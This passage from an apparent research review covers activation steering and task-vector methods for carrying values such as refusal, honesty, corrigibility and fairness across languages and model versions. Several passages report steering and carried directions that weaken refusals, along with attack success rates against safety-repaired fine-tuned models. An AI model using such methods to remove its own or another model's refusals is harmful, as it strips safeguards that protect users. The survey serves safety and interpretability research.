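Despite these differences, English directions often steer a model well in other languages. When Yoo and colleagues steered Qwen3-32B in nine languages, each language's own direction changed the model's behaviour only slightly more than the English direction did. Xu and colleagues similarly found that English directions controlled the Llama 2 chat models in other languages nearly as well as those languages' own directions.

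The result from Xu and colleagues gives narrow support to the claim that values can move between languages. They tested control for only one of their seven concepts, harmfulness, which was also the one the models recognised best. The test weakened the models' refusals, but steering can stop a model from refusing without giving it any other value, and they report no comparison with random directions to show how specific the effect was. Making a model's Swahili answers fairer would be a harder test. The models also date from 2022 and 2023.

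Later results on refusal are partly consistent with this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that refusal directions transfer among 14 languages, including when the source language is not English. They attribute this to the directions being nearly parallel. But *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) concludes that the English direction has limited power to make a model refuse in languages whose internal representations align only weakly with those of English.

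Strengthening refusals is closer to what developers want from a transferred value. *BabelSteering* (Stein, Meier and colleagues, 2026) applies safety directions derived from English in eight languages, and Yoo and colleagues cite it as evidence that such directions can increase refusals of harmful requests. A crude direction could do this by making the model refuse everything, so researchers also need to count refusals of harmless requests.

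*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports how often steered models refuse harmful and harmless requests in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba. Its method uses ten directions fitted on well-resourced languages to classify each request, and steers the model toward refusal only if the request is classified as harmful. Models steered this way refused 67.2% of harmful requests and 12.7% of harmless ones, compared with 51.9% and 18.3% for CAST, an earlier method that also steers selectively. The new method did not lower their scores on a multilingual knowledge exam. The paper's explanation is that the models detect harmful requests in these languages but fail to act on this. The steered models still did not refuse about a third of the harmful requests, some because the method misclassified them as harmless and others because steering did not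 produce a refusal.

*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) used only English activations to strengthen refusals in Igala, Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba. This lowered the four models' scores on the MMLU exam by less than 0.35 percentage points. But in some cases there was little room for improvement, and in others steering weakened refusals.

Some other directions have also transferred between languages. In *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026) used steering built from English syllogisms to improve logical reasoning in other languages, raising accuracy by up to 36%. Yoo and colleagues also cite a study by Kim and Kang (2026), in which a direction for an "evil" persona transferred better from well-resourced to poorly resourced languages than in reverse. Xu and colleagues found the same asymmetry for recognition.

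If each language's direction has a shared part and a language-specific part, averaging the directions of several languages should help, because the language-specific parts tend to cancel. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) supports this for positive and negative sentiment. In a Gemma 3 model, a direction built from word lists in several languages worked better than an English-only one in languages with little or moderate training data. In Icelandic, for instance, the English-only direction succeeded 62.3% of the time, and the multilingual one did better.

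### Metaphors and idioms

A valid syllogism is valid in every language, and people everywhere can tell praise from complaint. Many values depend more on local custom than either of these. Figurative language is a useful comparison because it depends heavily on the language. For example, "kick the bucket" loses its meaning if translated word for word.

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, extracted directions for idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm in up to six languages. Each direction was the mean difference between human-labelled figurative texts and literal image captions in the same language. They then prompted four models to continue a literal caption while adding a direction from another language. The prompt did not mention style. They used a judge model to check whether the continuation contained the intended figure of speech.

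Across 408 combinations of model, source, target and figure, the share of texts with the intended figure rose from 12.1% to 20.4%. There was a statistically significant increase in 233 combinations, a significant decrease in 6 and no clear change in the other 169. In separate tests within each language, random directions had little effect, so the increase probably did not come from a general disturbance of the model.

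To see how much survives the move, we can divide the effect of a carried direction by the effect of the native one. This share is the *recovery*. The table shows it for Qwen3-32B, with results averaged over the figures of speech and the source languages:

| Target language | No steering | Native direction | Directions from other languages | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.6% | 25.6% | 26.2% | 104% |
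| Chinese | 14.6% | 27.3% | 23.5% | 70% |
| Bengali | 0.9% | 9.0% | 2.6% | 21% |
| Spanish | 5.9% | 15.1% | 19.6% | 149% |
| Italian | 8.3% | 27.4% | 20.0% | 61% |
| German | 8.9% | 28.3% | 28.7% | 102% |

In Spanish, directions from other languages worked better than the Spanish one, which may be noisy or reflect peculiarities of the Spanish dataset. Directions from other languages worked poorly in Bengali, and on the smaller Qwen3-8B they did not help at all. That model evidently had some ability to produce the intended figure in Bengali, since it did so in 20.8% of its texts when explicitly told to.

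Yet Bengali directions worked well in other languages, where they raised the share of figurative texts by an average of 18.9 percentage points on Qwen3-8B, compared with 6.7 points for German directions. This doesn't fit the pattern of transfer from well-resourced to poorly resourced languages. Both results can be right, because Xu and colleagues measured recognition relative to the native direction, while Liu and colleagues measured steering. How clearly a direction can be found in a language doesn't determine how strongly the model responds to it in that language.

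Liu and colleagues also tested directly for a shared part. For each target language, they averaged the directions from the other languages, then removed from the native direction its component along this average. The average steered at least as well as the full native direction. The remainder steered worse and sometimes had no effect. We would expect this in the three-entry example if later layers respond mainly to the first entry.

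This shows that a tendency to write figuratively can move between languages, but not that the figures themselves move, because the judge only checked whether a German text contained an idiom, not whether the idiom was German or translated from Chinese. The same limit would apply to a value. An English direction for tradition might make a model's Hindi answers more respectful of tradition, but someone would still have to check whether the traditions were Indian or American.

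*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) suggests that such checks matter. It found that steering fitted to its benchmark did not carry over to wider cultural contexts, whereas a prompt changed the model's persona broadly. Steering also had about five times as much effect as prompting on questions where nothing needed correcting.

### Whether speakers mean the same thing

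How similarly a model represents fairness in English and Hindi does not establish whether English and Hindi speakers mean the same thing by it. A model might have nearly identical directions for fairness in both languages because it learned the concept from English text and applies it to every language. The high similarity would then reflect how little the model has learned about Hindi speakers' views. The directions might also differ even though speakers of two languages agree about fairness, because the model was trained on too little text in one of them.

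Translated test data can't separate these cases, because translation keeps the moral judgement of the original. For example, Xu and colleagues used a fairness pair that contrasts a mother doing yardwork with a mother cooking, and counted the first as the fair version because it goes against a stereotype. In Telugu or Swahili, the translated pair still tests that stereotype, whether or not it is the relevant one for speakers of those languages. Xu and colleagues note that some cultures understand duty mainly as individual responsibility and others as social obligation, but they leave such differences to future work.

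Xu and colleagues suggest that the mistakes an English direction makes in another language could reveal where the values differ. But mistakes can also come from poor translation or the model's weak grasp of the language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) analyses 1.9 million responses to harmful requests in 10 languages. Some requests were much more likely to get past a model's safeguards in one language than another. Overall translation quality explained little of this, but severe mistranslations, which native speakers confirmed, explained many of the extreme cases. Koyejo adds that cultural mismatches may also contribute. Translation errors are therefore unlikely to explain the broad patterns that Xu and colleagues found, but they make individual mistakes a poor guide to cultural differences.

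Research on people gives the best reason to expect some common meaning across languages. Schwartz's circle fits samples from 67 nations, so people in very different societies roughly agree on which values go together and which conflict. But this agreement is about abstract goals. Two people can both see conformity as opposed to self-direction and still disagree about whether contradicting one's father in public violates a norm. Contrast pairs use concrete cases like this one, so such disagreements could affect the direction found from them.

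Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, have a design that comes closer to separating language from culture. They compare literal translations of harmful prompts with versions adapted to the local culture, in the same language. For each version, they compute the mean difference between harmful and safe prompts, r_ℓ, and measure how much of the English direction r_en it retains:

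retained share = (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en)

Unlike cosine similarity, the retained share also falls when the target direction is shorter. If r_en is (2, 0) and r_ℓ is (1, 1), the cosine similarity is 0.71 but the retained share is 50%. Yoo and colleagues found that four African languages preserved the English refusal signal only weakly.

The same design would work for a value such as benevolence. Native speakers would write contrast pairs about situations from their own lives, and the researcher would compare these with pairs translated from English. If the English direction worked on the translated pairs but not the native ones, the model's command of the language would be an unlikely explanation, because both sets are in the same language. The remaining explanations would be the situations themselves and what the speakers count as benevolent. A second group of speakers could help tell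 these apart by judging the translated pairs.

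## Moving a value between versions of the same model

Developers often release a model as a base version that only continues text, a chat version and a version trained to reason at length before answering. Other people then fine-tune these for medicine, law or another language. Each round of training can weaken a value learned in an earlier one, so it would be useful to carry the value over without repeating the training. Researchers do this by copying either a direction in the activations or a change in the weights from one version to another.

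### Why copying a direction can work

The axes of a model's activation space are largely arbitrary. If we rotated every activation and adjusted the weights to match, the model would produce the same text. Two models that start from different random weights therefore end up with different axes, even if they are trained on the same data. One might represent fairness as (1, 0) and the other as (0, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the second model's activations would then leave fairness unchanged and alter something else. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found such rotations between small models with different random starts. In one model family, copied directions had the opposite of their intended effect. The paper recommends fitting a rotation before copying anything between such models.

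Fine-tuning starts from weights that already work together. Changing the axes of the model's activation space would mean changing all the layers together, which wouldn't improve the model's answers. Most of the axes should therefore stay the same, so a researcher can copy a direction from one version to another without an activation map, although some researchers fit one anyway.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives some indirect evidence that fine-tuning leaves older structure in place. It measures how the prediction error of a Llama 3 8B chat model varies as its weights change, and compares this pattern before and after fine-tuning. The pattern changed by 20.37% for general text but only 1.46% for harmful content. Because the comparison concerns weights, it is weak evidence about any particular direction in the activations.

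### Directions from early in training

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) tested how long a direction stays usable in OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers publish snapshots (checkpoints) from throughout its initial training. The researchers extracted directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 checkpoints, then used them to steer the finished chat model. None of these traits is a value in Schwartz's sense, but evil and sycophancy are close to the opposites of benevolence and honesty.

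Early checkpoints can't follow instructions, so the prompts described a character called Alex and left a sentence for the model to continue, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". A judge model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers kept those that scored above 50 on both and computed the mean difference between continuations about a character with the trait and those about a character with the opposite trait.

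The first usable directions appeared after 0.22% of the initial training, or about 13 billion tokens. Directions may exist earlier, but the method couldn't find them because it needs coherent examples, which the model couldn't yet write. The direction for evil reached nearly its full effect almost at once, while the direction for humour still had barely any effect when the initial training ended.

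When Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered a checkpoint with its own direction, sycophancy scores rose by as much as 42.5 points. Across the four traits, such directions had 3 to 10 times the effect of random directions and of directions computed from shuffled labels.

Directions from early in training also steered the finished chat model, and later ones generally did so more strongly. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to those from the end of the initial training, which is a substantial overlap because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. If the finished model responded only to the final direction, a push along the earliest one would have about 30% of the effect of an equal push along the final one.

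There are two reasons for caution. Moskvoretskii and colleagues copied the direction to the finished model but chose new steering strengths for it. They also tested random directions only on the checkpoints.

Later training on example answers weakened only the effect of the impoliteness direction. The effects of the evil and sycophancy directions fell in the next stage, when the developers trained the model to prefer some answers over others. Most results were similar in a second model, Apertus-8B, but evil directions taken before it had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat version.

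A direction can also be copied from a fine-tuned version back to the original. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, audited 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Of 19 general traits, such as sarcasm, 16 in Qwen and 7 in gpt-oss-20b were low without steering and rose with it. For one harmful trait, they could not extract a direction from gpt-oss-20b, but a direction from a fine-tuned version had a substantial effect in the original. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a model has no such direction. The size of the effect is uncertain because they did not compare it with the effect of random directions and used gpt-oss-20b to judge its own answers.

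### A failure in a reasoning-trained sibling

Steering worked much less well in an experiment on a reasoning model. Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, built a set of 470 questions that invite 11 kinds of biased judgement, such as ignoring how common something is. They compared the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training the base version on text from its reasoning model R1. The chat model gave the biased answer 33.2% of the time, and R1-Distill 25.5%.

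Liu and Sreedhar then steered both models on three kinds of question where bias remained common. They took a probe's direction, fitted to activations from just before the model starts its answer, and added it at a constant strength throughout. In the chat model, the share of biased answers rose steadily from 31% at a strength of +5 to 69% at −5, and the output stayed coherent. In R1-Distill, a probe could still detect the bias, but steering barely affected it. They tried four layers, including the one where a probe detected the bias best, and the share fluctuated only slightly. At one layer, it varied by 5 percentage points over the whole range of strengths, with no steady trend.

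The experiment found no native direction that controls R1-Distill either, so the failure may not be due to transfer. Liu and Sreedhar limit their conclusion to this simple form of steering and don't rule out success from steering several layers or adjusting the strength as the model writes.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, steered R1-Distill with a direction from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They studied backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They ran texts written by R1-Distill through both models and computed a mean-difference direction in each, using activations from shortly before the backtracking. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

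The direction from the base model made R1-Distill backtrack about as much as R1-Distill's own direction did, and clearly more than random noise did. But neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model already represented something that R1-Distill later learned to use as a cue for backtracking.

So R1-Distill does respond to steering, at least for backtracking. Several differences could explain why Liu and Sreedhar had less success. They used a probe, and a probe can be accurate and still steer poorly. They also fitted it on activations from before the model had written anything, while Ward and colleagues used activations from the reasoning itself. A reasoning model also writes at length before answering, so it has time to correct an initial push toward a biased answer.

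Bias is also difficult to use for such tests. *CogBias* (2026) reports that random directions, and directions at right angles to the learned ones, reduced bias scores about as much as the learned directions did, so any large enough disturbance seemed to lower the scores. That is unlikely to explain Liu and Sreedhar's result in the chat model, because steering in opposite directions had opposite effects there.

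### Adding a difference in weights

The other route leaves activations alone and changes the model's weights. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced it in 2022 in *Editing models with task arithmetic*. Let θ be the list of all of a model's weights. We take the weights after training for a value and subtract the weights before it:

τ = θ_after − θ_before

This difference is a *task vector*. We then add it to another version of the model, multiplied by a number λ that sets its strength:

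θ_new = θ_target + λτ

Suppose a model has only three weights. Before training for honesty they are (0.50, −0.20, 1.00), and afterwards they are (0.56, −0.20, 0.90), so τ is (0.06, 0, −0.10). A medical version of the same model has the weights (0.48, −0.10, 1.04). Adding all of τ to them (λ = 1) gives (0.54, −0.10, 0.94), and adding half of it (λ = 0.5) gives (0.51, −0.10, 0.99).

The two models must have the same architecture for this to work, because each weight in one needs a counterpart in the other. They must also descend from the same weights. Otherwise the third weight might serve quite different functions in the two models, and subtracting 0.10 from it would only cause damage.

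Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, used this method for the five broad traits in the most common model of human personality. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B ten times, on 10,000 dialogues each, to make it high or low in each trait. They then added the differences to other versions, including Korean and Chinese ones. To measure personality, they interviewed the models with a standard questionnaire, and a GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5. These are the results for extraversion:

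| Model | Original score | High extraversion | Low extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned directly | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.95 |
| Korean version, difference added | 3.15 | 4.44 | 3.00 |
| Chinese version, difference added | 2.25 | 3.75 | 2.13 |

High extraversion carried over well, but low extraversion hardly did. The dialogues were in English, so the change had to carry over to another language as well as through a round of fine-tuning. But the new model had only a weakened form of the Korean training. Sun and colleagues built it by adding 1.4 times the personality difference and 0.6 times the difference from Korean training to the original Llama, instead of adding the personality difference to the finished Korean model.

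Subtracting a difference worked less well than adding one. Subtracting the high-extraversion difference lowered the extraversion score from 2.80 to 1.35, as intended. Subtracting the low-extraversion difference should have raised the score, but it fell slightly, to 2.75. Sun and colleagues write that subtracting low-trait differences increased the scores, but all five scores fell in their results. The models also began to answer with disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings". All ten differences overlapped, probably because each also included what the model had learned about chatting like a person, and subtraction removed some of that.

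The overlap also made it harder to combine traits. The correlation between λ and the questionnaire score was above 0.9 with a single trait, but fell to about 0.58 with five traits at once. It was 0.65 when Sun and colleagues randomly dropped half of the weight changes and doubled the rest to reduce interference. Prompting gave a correlation of 0.83. The model also became worse at following instructions when the strengths added up to more than 2.

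### Repairing safety after fine-tuning

Most recent work on carrying desirable behaviour between versions concerns safety, because fine-tuning on harmless medical or financial texts can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, combine the two routes in a method called SPECTRA. They take the refusal direction r from the original chat model and write it into the fine-tuned model's weights. In the simplest version, a weight matrix W becomes

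W′ = W + α r rᵀ W

If W turns an input into h, then W′ turns it into h + α(r·h)r. This amounts to steering along r with a strength that depends on how far h already points that way. For example, if r is (0.6, 0.8), α is 0.1 and h is (2, 1), then r·h is 2 and the edit adds (0.12, 0.16) to h. If h is instead (2, −1.5), then r·h is 0 and h stays the same. The full method also limits the change to the part of h that is most active when the model processes harmful requests.

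Chhabra and colleagues tested five fine-tuned models with harmful requests from each model's own field, and with 1,000 harmless instructions.

| Fine-tuned model | Harmful requests answered, before | Harmful requests answered, after | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 28.8% | 11.6% | +0.2 points |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% | 6.5% | −0.8 points |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% | 7.1% | +0.1 points |
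| Gemma 2, medical | 20.0% | 5.4% | +0.3 points |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% | 7.0% | +1.3 points |

The repaired models didn't refuse everything, whereas ordinary steering with a fixed refusal direction raised refusals of harmless requests by about 94 points on average. Automatically optimised attacks still succeeded 43% of the time on the repaired law model, down from 66%, and 47% of the time on the repaired Llama 2 finance model, down from 62%.

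SPECTRA mostly had little effect on other abilities. The largest loss on five general tests was in the Gemma 2 finance model, whose score on yes/no reading questions fell from 91% to 86%. In long conversations, the same model's score for remembering earlier instructions fell from 29% to 13%, but the medical version's rose from 10% to 24%. Because these scores are low and changed in both directions, it is hard to tell whether SPECTRA caused the changes.

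In the medical Llama 2, the original chat model's refusal direction worked better than the fine-tuned model's own. In a test of the simple version of the method, optimised attacks succeeded 31% of the time without repair, 25% with the fine-tuned model's direction and 4% with the original model's. Chhabra and colleagues found that fine-tuning had weakened both directions about equally, and they attribute the original direction's advantage to its acting more selectively on harmful requests. In four of the five models, fine-tuning also moved the layer that gave the best refusal direction, in one case by ten layers. In the medical Llama 2, the original direction worked better at the new layer than at the old one.

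Other methods add a weight difference that represents safety. *EnchTable* (2025) and *LSSF* (2026) both compute it by subtracting the weights of an unsafe copy from those of an aligned model. *EnchTable* then scales the difference to limit interference with the fine-tuned model's task. *LSSF* finds that part of the difference harms performance on general tasks, so it extracts only the safety-related components.

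*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) argues that no fixed correction can repair every fine-tuned model. Its method trains a separate network to compute a correction for each adapter, the small set of weights that some forms of fine-tuning add. Across eight fields and models of up to 72 billion parameters, these corrections cut the success rate of attacks from about 70% to about 13% while keeping about 88% of the models' specialist knowledge. The larger models make this a broader test than SPECTRA's, but losing the other 12% could be unacceptable in a medical model. SPECTRA seems to contradict the paper's argument, since it repaired several models with the same direction, but Chhabra and colleagues adjusted the strength and the size of the affected subspace for individual models, so their correction wasn't entirely fixed.

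### Choosing between the routes

| | Adding a direction to activations | Adding a difference in weights |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Often about 100 contrast pairs and no training of the model | Fine-tuning a copy of the model |
| What one has to store | A few thousand numbers per layer | Up to one number for every weight |
| Running the model | Needs software that changes activations | Needs no special software |
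| Permanence | Lasts while the software applies it | Stays in the saved model |
| Reversal | Set the strength to zero | Subtract the difference or reload the old weights |

Steering is better for experiments and for cases where the strength should depend on the prompt. A weight difference suits a developer who wants to distribute a model that keeps the value wherever it runs. Like steering, SPECTRA needs no fine-tuning, but its effect is permanent unless someone restores the old weights.

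Changing a model's weights and steering its activations can't fully replace each other. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out that changing a layer's weights alters only the update the layer adds to the residual stream, while steering after the layer acts on the sum of the incoming stream and that update, and can't treat the two separately. In the paper's experiments, training weight changes and steering together worked better than training either alone.

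## Carrying a value direction into an unrelated model

Unrelated models don't share their axes, and their activation vectors often differ in length, so moving a direction between them requires a map from one model's activations to the other's. A good map would let someone extract a value direction in a small model and reuse it in much larger ones.

### Why copying fails

Copying a direction unchanged fails even when the two models' activations have the same length. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both use 4,096 entries, and Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried copying directions between them in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*. On two-choice questions about corrigibility, Llama 3.1 gave the corrigible answer a probability of 82% without steering and 90% with its own corrigibility direction. A direction from Llama 2 raised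 the probability to 91% when they passed it through a map, but lowered it to 48% when they copied it unchanged. With copied directions, the probabilities for all seven behaviours they tested in Llama 3.1 were between 48% and 55%, about what guessing would give.

### Fitting the map

Fitting a map requires activations from both models for the same text. This is easy if both models split text into the same tokens. If they don't, one option is to use only the last token of each text, where both models have read everything. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead matched tokens by their text. If the first model reads "1989" as a single token and the second reads "198" and "9", they pair the first model's activation at "1989" with the second's at "9", where it has read the whole number. This aligned 99.2% of 1,000 texts for a Llama and a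 Qwen model.

Researchers must also decide which layers to pair, and most choose layers at the same relative depth. Sadeghi and Becker, for example, paired layer 14 of a 32-layer model with layer 21 of a 48-layer one, since both are about 44% of the way through.

The map then predicts the target's activation from the source's:

h_target ≈ h_source F + c

F is a matrix with one row for each entry of the source's activations and one column for each entry of the target's, and c is a constant offset. *Least squares* chooses the F and c that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors. A map from 4,096 entries to 5,120 contains about 21 million numbers, but a formula gives the best ones. With fewer than about 4,096 training activations, infinitely many maps fit perfectly, and most of them would do badly on new text. *Ridge regression* reduces this problem by penalising large entries in F, much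 as regularisation does for probes.

Extreme activations can also distort the fit, because squaring the errors makes large ones count far more than small ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken found activations in Qwen3-8B that were up to ten times as long as the median, especially at the first token. When they trained their own kind of map, they left out any activation more than twice as long as the median.

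### Passing a direction through

Suppose that the source's activations have two entries and the target's have three, and that fitting gives a matrix F with the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, −1). Each row is what one unit of a source entry contributes to the target's activation. The direction (1, 2) contains one unit of the first entry and two of the second, so it becomes

1 × (1, 0, 1) + 2 × (0, 2, −1) = (1, 4, −1)

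This calculation leaves out the offset c, because a direction is a difference between activations. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations for a contrast pair, then the difference between their converted versions is

(h⁺F + c) − (h⁻F + c) = (h⁺ − h⁻)F

For example, let c be (5, 0, 3), h⁻ be (1, 1) and h⁺ be (2, 3). The map converts h⁻ to (6, 2, 3) and h⁺ to (7, 6, 2), and the difference is again (1, 4, −1).

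*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless describes adding the offset to the converted direction. In the example, this would give (6, 4, 2), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.63 to the correct result. If the paper's experiments did this, its results may understate how well directions carry over.

The converted direction usually needs rescaling, partly because activations differ greatly in size between models. Sadeghi and Becker report that the average variance of an activation's entries, among texts of the same class, was about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B, so entries typically varied more than 600 times as much in Gemma. The ridge penalty also tends to make converted directions too short. Sadeghi and Becker therefore scale each converted direction to length one and multiply it by a chosen fraction of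 the length of the activation they are steering. That fraction is the steering strength, and a strength tuned in the source model may not suit the target.

A probe needs a different rule because it scores an activation instead of shifting it. To use a source probe w on the target, the researcher fits a second map G from the target's activations back to the source's. The score is then w·(h_target G), which is the same as applying the vector Gw directly to the target's activations. Gw generally differs from the vector we get by passing w through F, though the two agree if the map is a rotation.

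### Why a good map might exist

A formula this simple is not guaranteed to predict one model's activations from another's. People usually expect it to work because of the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different data, for different purposes, or from images instead of text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real things only by their shadows. Training data are like the shadows, and models trained on different data may still arrive at the same picture of the reality behind them.

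Bello and colleagues propose a narrower version for models that use the same tokens and learn from the same data. They start from the linear representation hypothesis. If both models represent the same concepts in the same amounts, a map only has to turn the source's direction for each concept into the target's.

The linear map F can't convert every concept perfectly when a model represents more concepts than its activations have entries. Suppose a source with two entries represents three concepts as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If F converts the first two correctly, it must send the third to 0.6 times the target's first direction plus 0.8 times its second. If the target represents the third concept elsewhere, no linear map can convert all three correctly. A fitted map is therefore a compromise that can convert one value well and another poorly.

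To support their version, Bello and colleagues took 16,384 autoencoder features from each of two Gemma 2 models and used regression to predict the smaller model's feature directions from the larger model's. The total error was about 114, far less than for random matrices. But if these directions have length one, as autoencoder directions usually do, the same regression would leave an error of about 113 between two unrelated sets, because it has 3,584 adjustable numbers for every 16,384 values it fits. The random matrices may have done worse only because their entries were larger.

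*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so it has much less freedom than a general linear map. The paper fits a rotation to the directions for some words, uses it to convert the directions for other words that share no stem with the first set, and steers the receiving model with the results. It compares these with the receiving model's own directions, random directions, and directions converted by a rotation fitted to shuffled word pairs. The controls are careful, but the paper tests directions for single words, which are much simpler than values.

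### From small chat models to large base models

In *CONTRANS* (2024), Dong, Wu and colleagues used small chat models, already trained to behave well, to improve larger base models. To find an honesty direction, they put an instruction to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person before each TruthfulQA question, without using the answers, and computed the mean difference between a 7-billion-parameter chat model's activations under the two instructions. They then used a least-squares map to transfer the direction to larger base models and steered those models with it. The table shows how often each model gave its highest probability to the correct answer.

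| Base model | No steering | Direction from the 7B chat model | Direction from the larger chat version | The larger chat version itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 17.9% | 36.5% | 35.9% | 36.8% |
| Code Llama 13B | 17.3% | 32.9% | 33.2% | 32.9% |
| Llama 13B | 19.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% | 36.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 22.1% | 33.9% | 28.0% | 30.2% |
| Code Llama 70B | 19.6% | 33.4% | 26.2% | 23.7% |

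With the carried direction, the base version of Llama 2 13B did almost as well as the chat version, and both 70-billion-parameter models did better than their chat versions. The carried direction also matched or beat the direction from the larger chat version in nearly every case. The latter comes from a model related to the one being steered, so it isn't quite a native direction. The main experiments also didn't include a random direction of equal size for comparison.

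It is less clear that the direction carried honesty. When Dong and colleagues extracted it from the 7-billion-parameter base model instead of the chat model, Llama 2 13B reached only 25.1%. They conclude that base models already have the concept and that chat training activates it. But chat models are also better at following an instruction to pretend to be someone, so part of the direction may come from acting out the instruction, as with the prompted directions that Han and colleagues studied.

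The results for toxicity were somewhat weaker. Dong and colleagues computed a direction from toxic and harmless statements about social groups, then gave the base models prompts that tend to draw hateful continuations. Carried directions reduced the share of toxic responses from 88% to 45% on average across six models. Directions from the larger chat versions worked better in four of the five models where they could be compared, and in those four the carried directions achieved 60% to 88% of the same reduction. In the fifth, Code Llama 70B, the carried direction reduced toxic responses from 89% to 52%, while the chat version's direction didn't reduce them at all. Steering made the models only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Stronger steering could eliminate toxic responses but often made the output meaningless, so Dong and colleagues chose the strength on separate examples.

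All these pairs come from one family of models. To see how much this matters, Dong and colleagues steered the original Llama 7B, which scored 17.6% on TruthfulQA, with honesty directions from five chat models. Directions from the three models built on Llama 2 raised its score by 7.5 to 12.6 points. Those from a Gemma model and a Mistral model raised it by only 5.8 and 3.8 points, even though both models scored higher than Llama 2's chat version.

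Very small models may have nothing to transfer. Among Pythia models, which share their training data and design, emotion directions had no useful effect when moved into or out of the models with 14 and 70 million parameters. Activations for different emotions only became distinguishable in the 410-million-parameter model. Dong and colleagues suggest that a transferred direction pushes the target model along a direction it already has and doesn't create a new concept.

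### Between models from different companies

Huang and colleagues moved directions in both directions between all pairs of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2 7B. They tested eleven concepts. These are some of the results with Llama 2 as the target:

| Concept and measure | No steering | Native direction | From Qwen2 | From Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility, probability of that answer | 63.8% | 91.2% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
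| Survival instinct, probability of that answer | 33.9% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Sycophancy, probability of that answer | 69.2% | 70.1% | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| Preference for immediate rewards, probability of that answer | 74.6% | 73.3% | 73.0% | 73.6% |
| Fairness, use of words such as "women" (lower is better) | 98% | 56% | 64% | 54% |

For the seven concepts with multiple-choice questions, the carried and native directions gave results within about two percentage points of each other in all 42 comparisons. In four of them, both directions moved the model the wrong way, so the problem was evidently the target model's response to steering rather than the map.

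This close agreement is partly a result of the method, because Huang and colleagues fitted each map on the contrast pairs for the concept they were moving. If there are fewer texts than dimensions in the source model's activations, least squares can usually fit all the texts exactly, in which case the mean difference carried over from the source is identical to the target model's own.

A harder test is to move one concept's direction with a map fitted on another concept's pairs. Corrigibility still rose in Llama 2, but only to 73.6% with the direction from Qwen2 and 84.0% with the one from Llama 3.1. Across the seven concepts, the probability of the intended answer fell in 4 of 42 comparisons, no more often than with the matching maps. But the scores GPT-4o mini gave written answers for the concept fell in 16 of 42 comparisons, up from 6 with the matching maps. The maps therefore capture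 something that isn't specific to the texts used to fit them, but the transfer is less reliable than the multiple-choice results suggest.

In further tests, directions carried from one model to another changed how happy or fearful the answers sounded. They also weakened refusals, even when the directions came from a much smaller model. When Huang and colleagues replaced the fitted map with a random matrix, most answers were again close to guessing, which shows that not every conversion works.

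Sadeghi and Becker fitted the map on neutral sentences from Wikipedia to avoid fitting it on the concept being moved. They moved directions for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, and compared them with native directions at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. They measured each probe by the probability that it scores a random positive text above a random negative one, which is 0.5 by chance. If the native probe scores 0.90 and the carried one 0.84, the carried probe keeps 0.34/0.40, or 85%, of the native probe's performance above chance.

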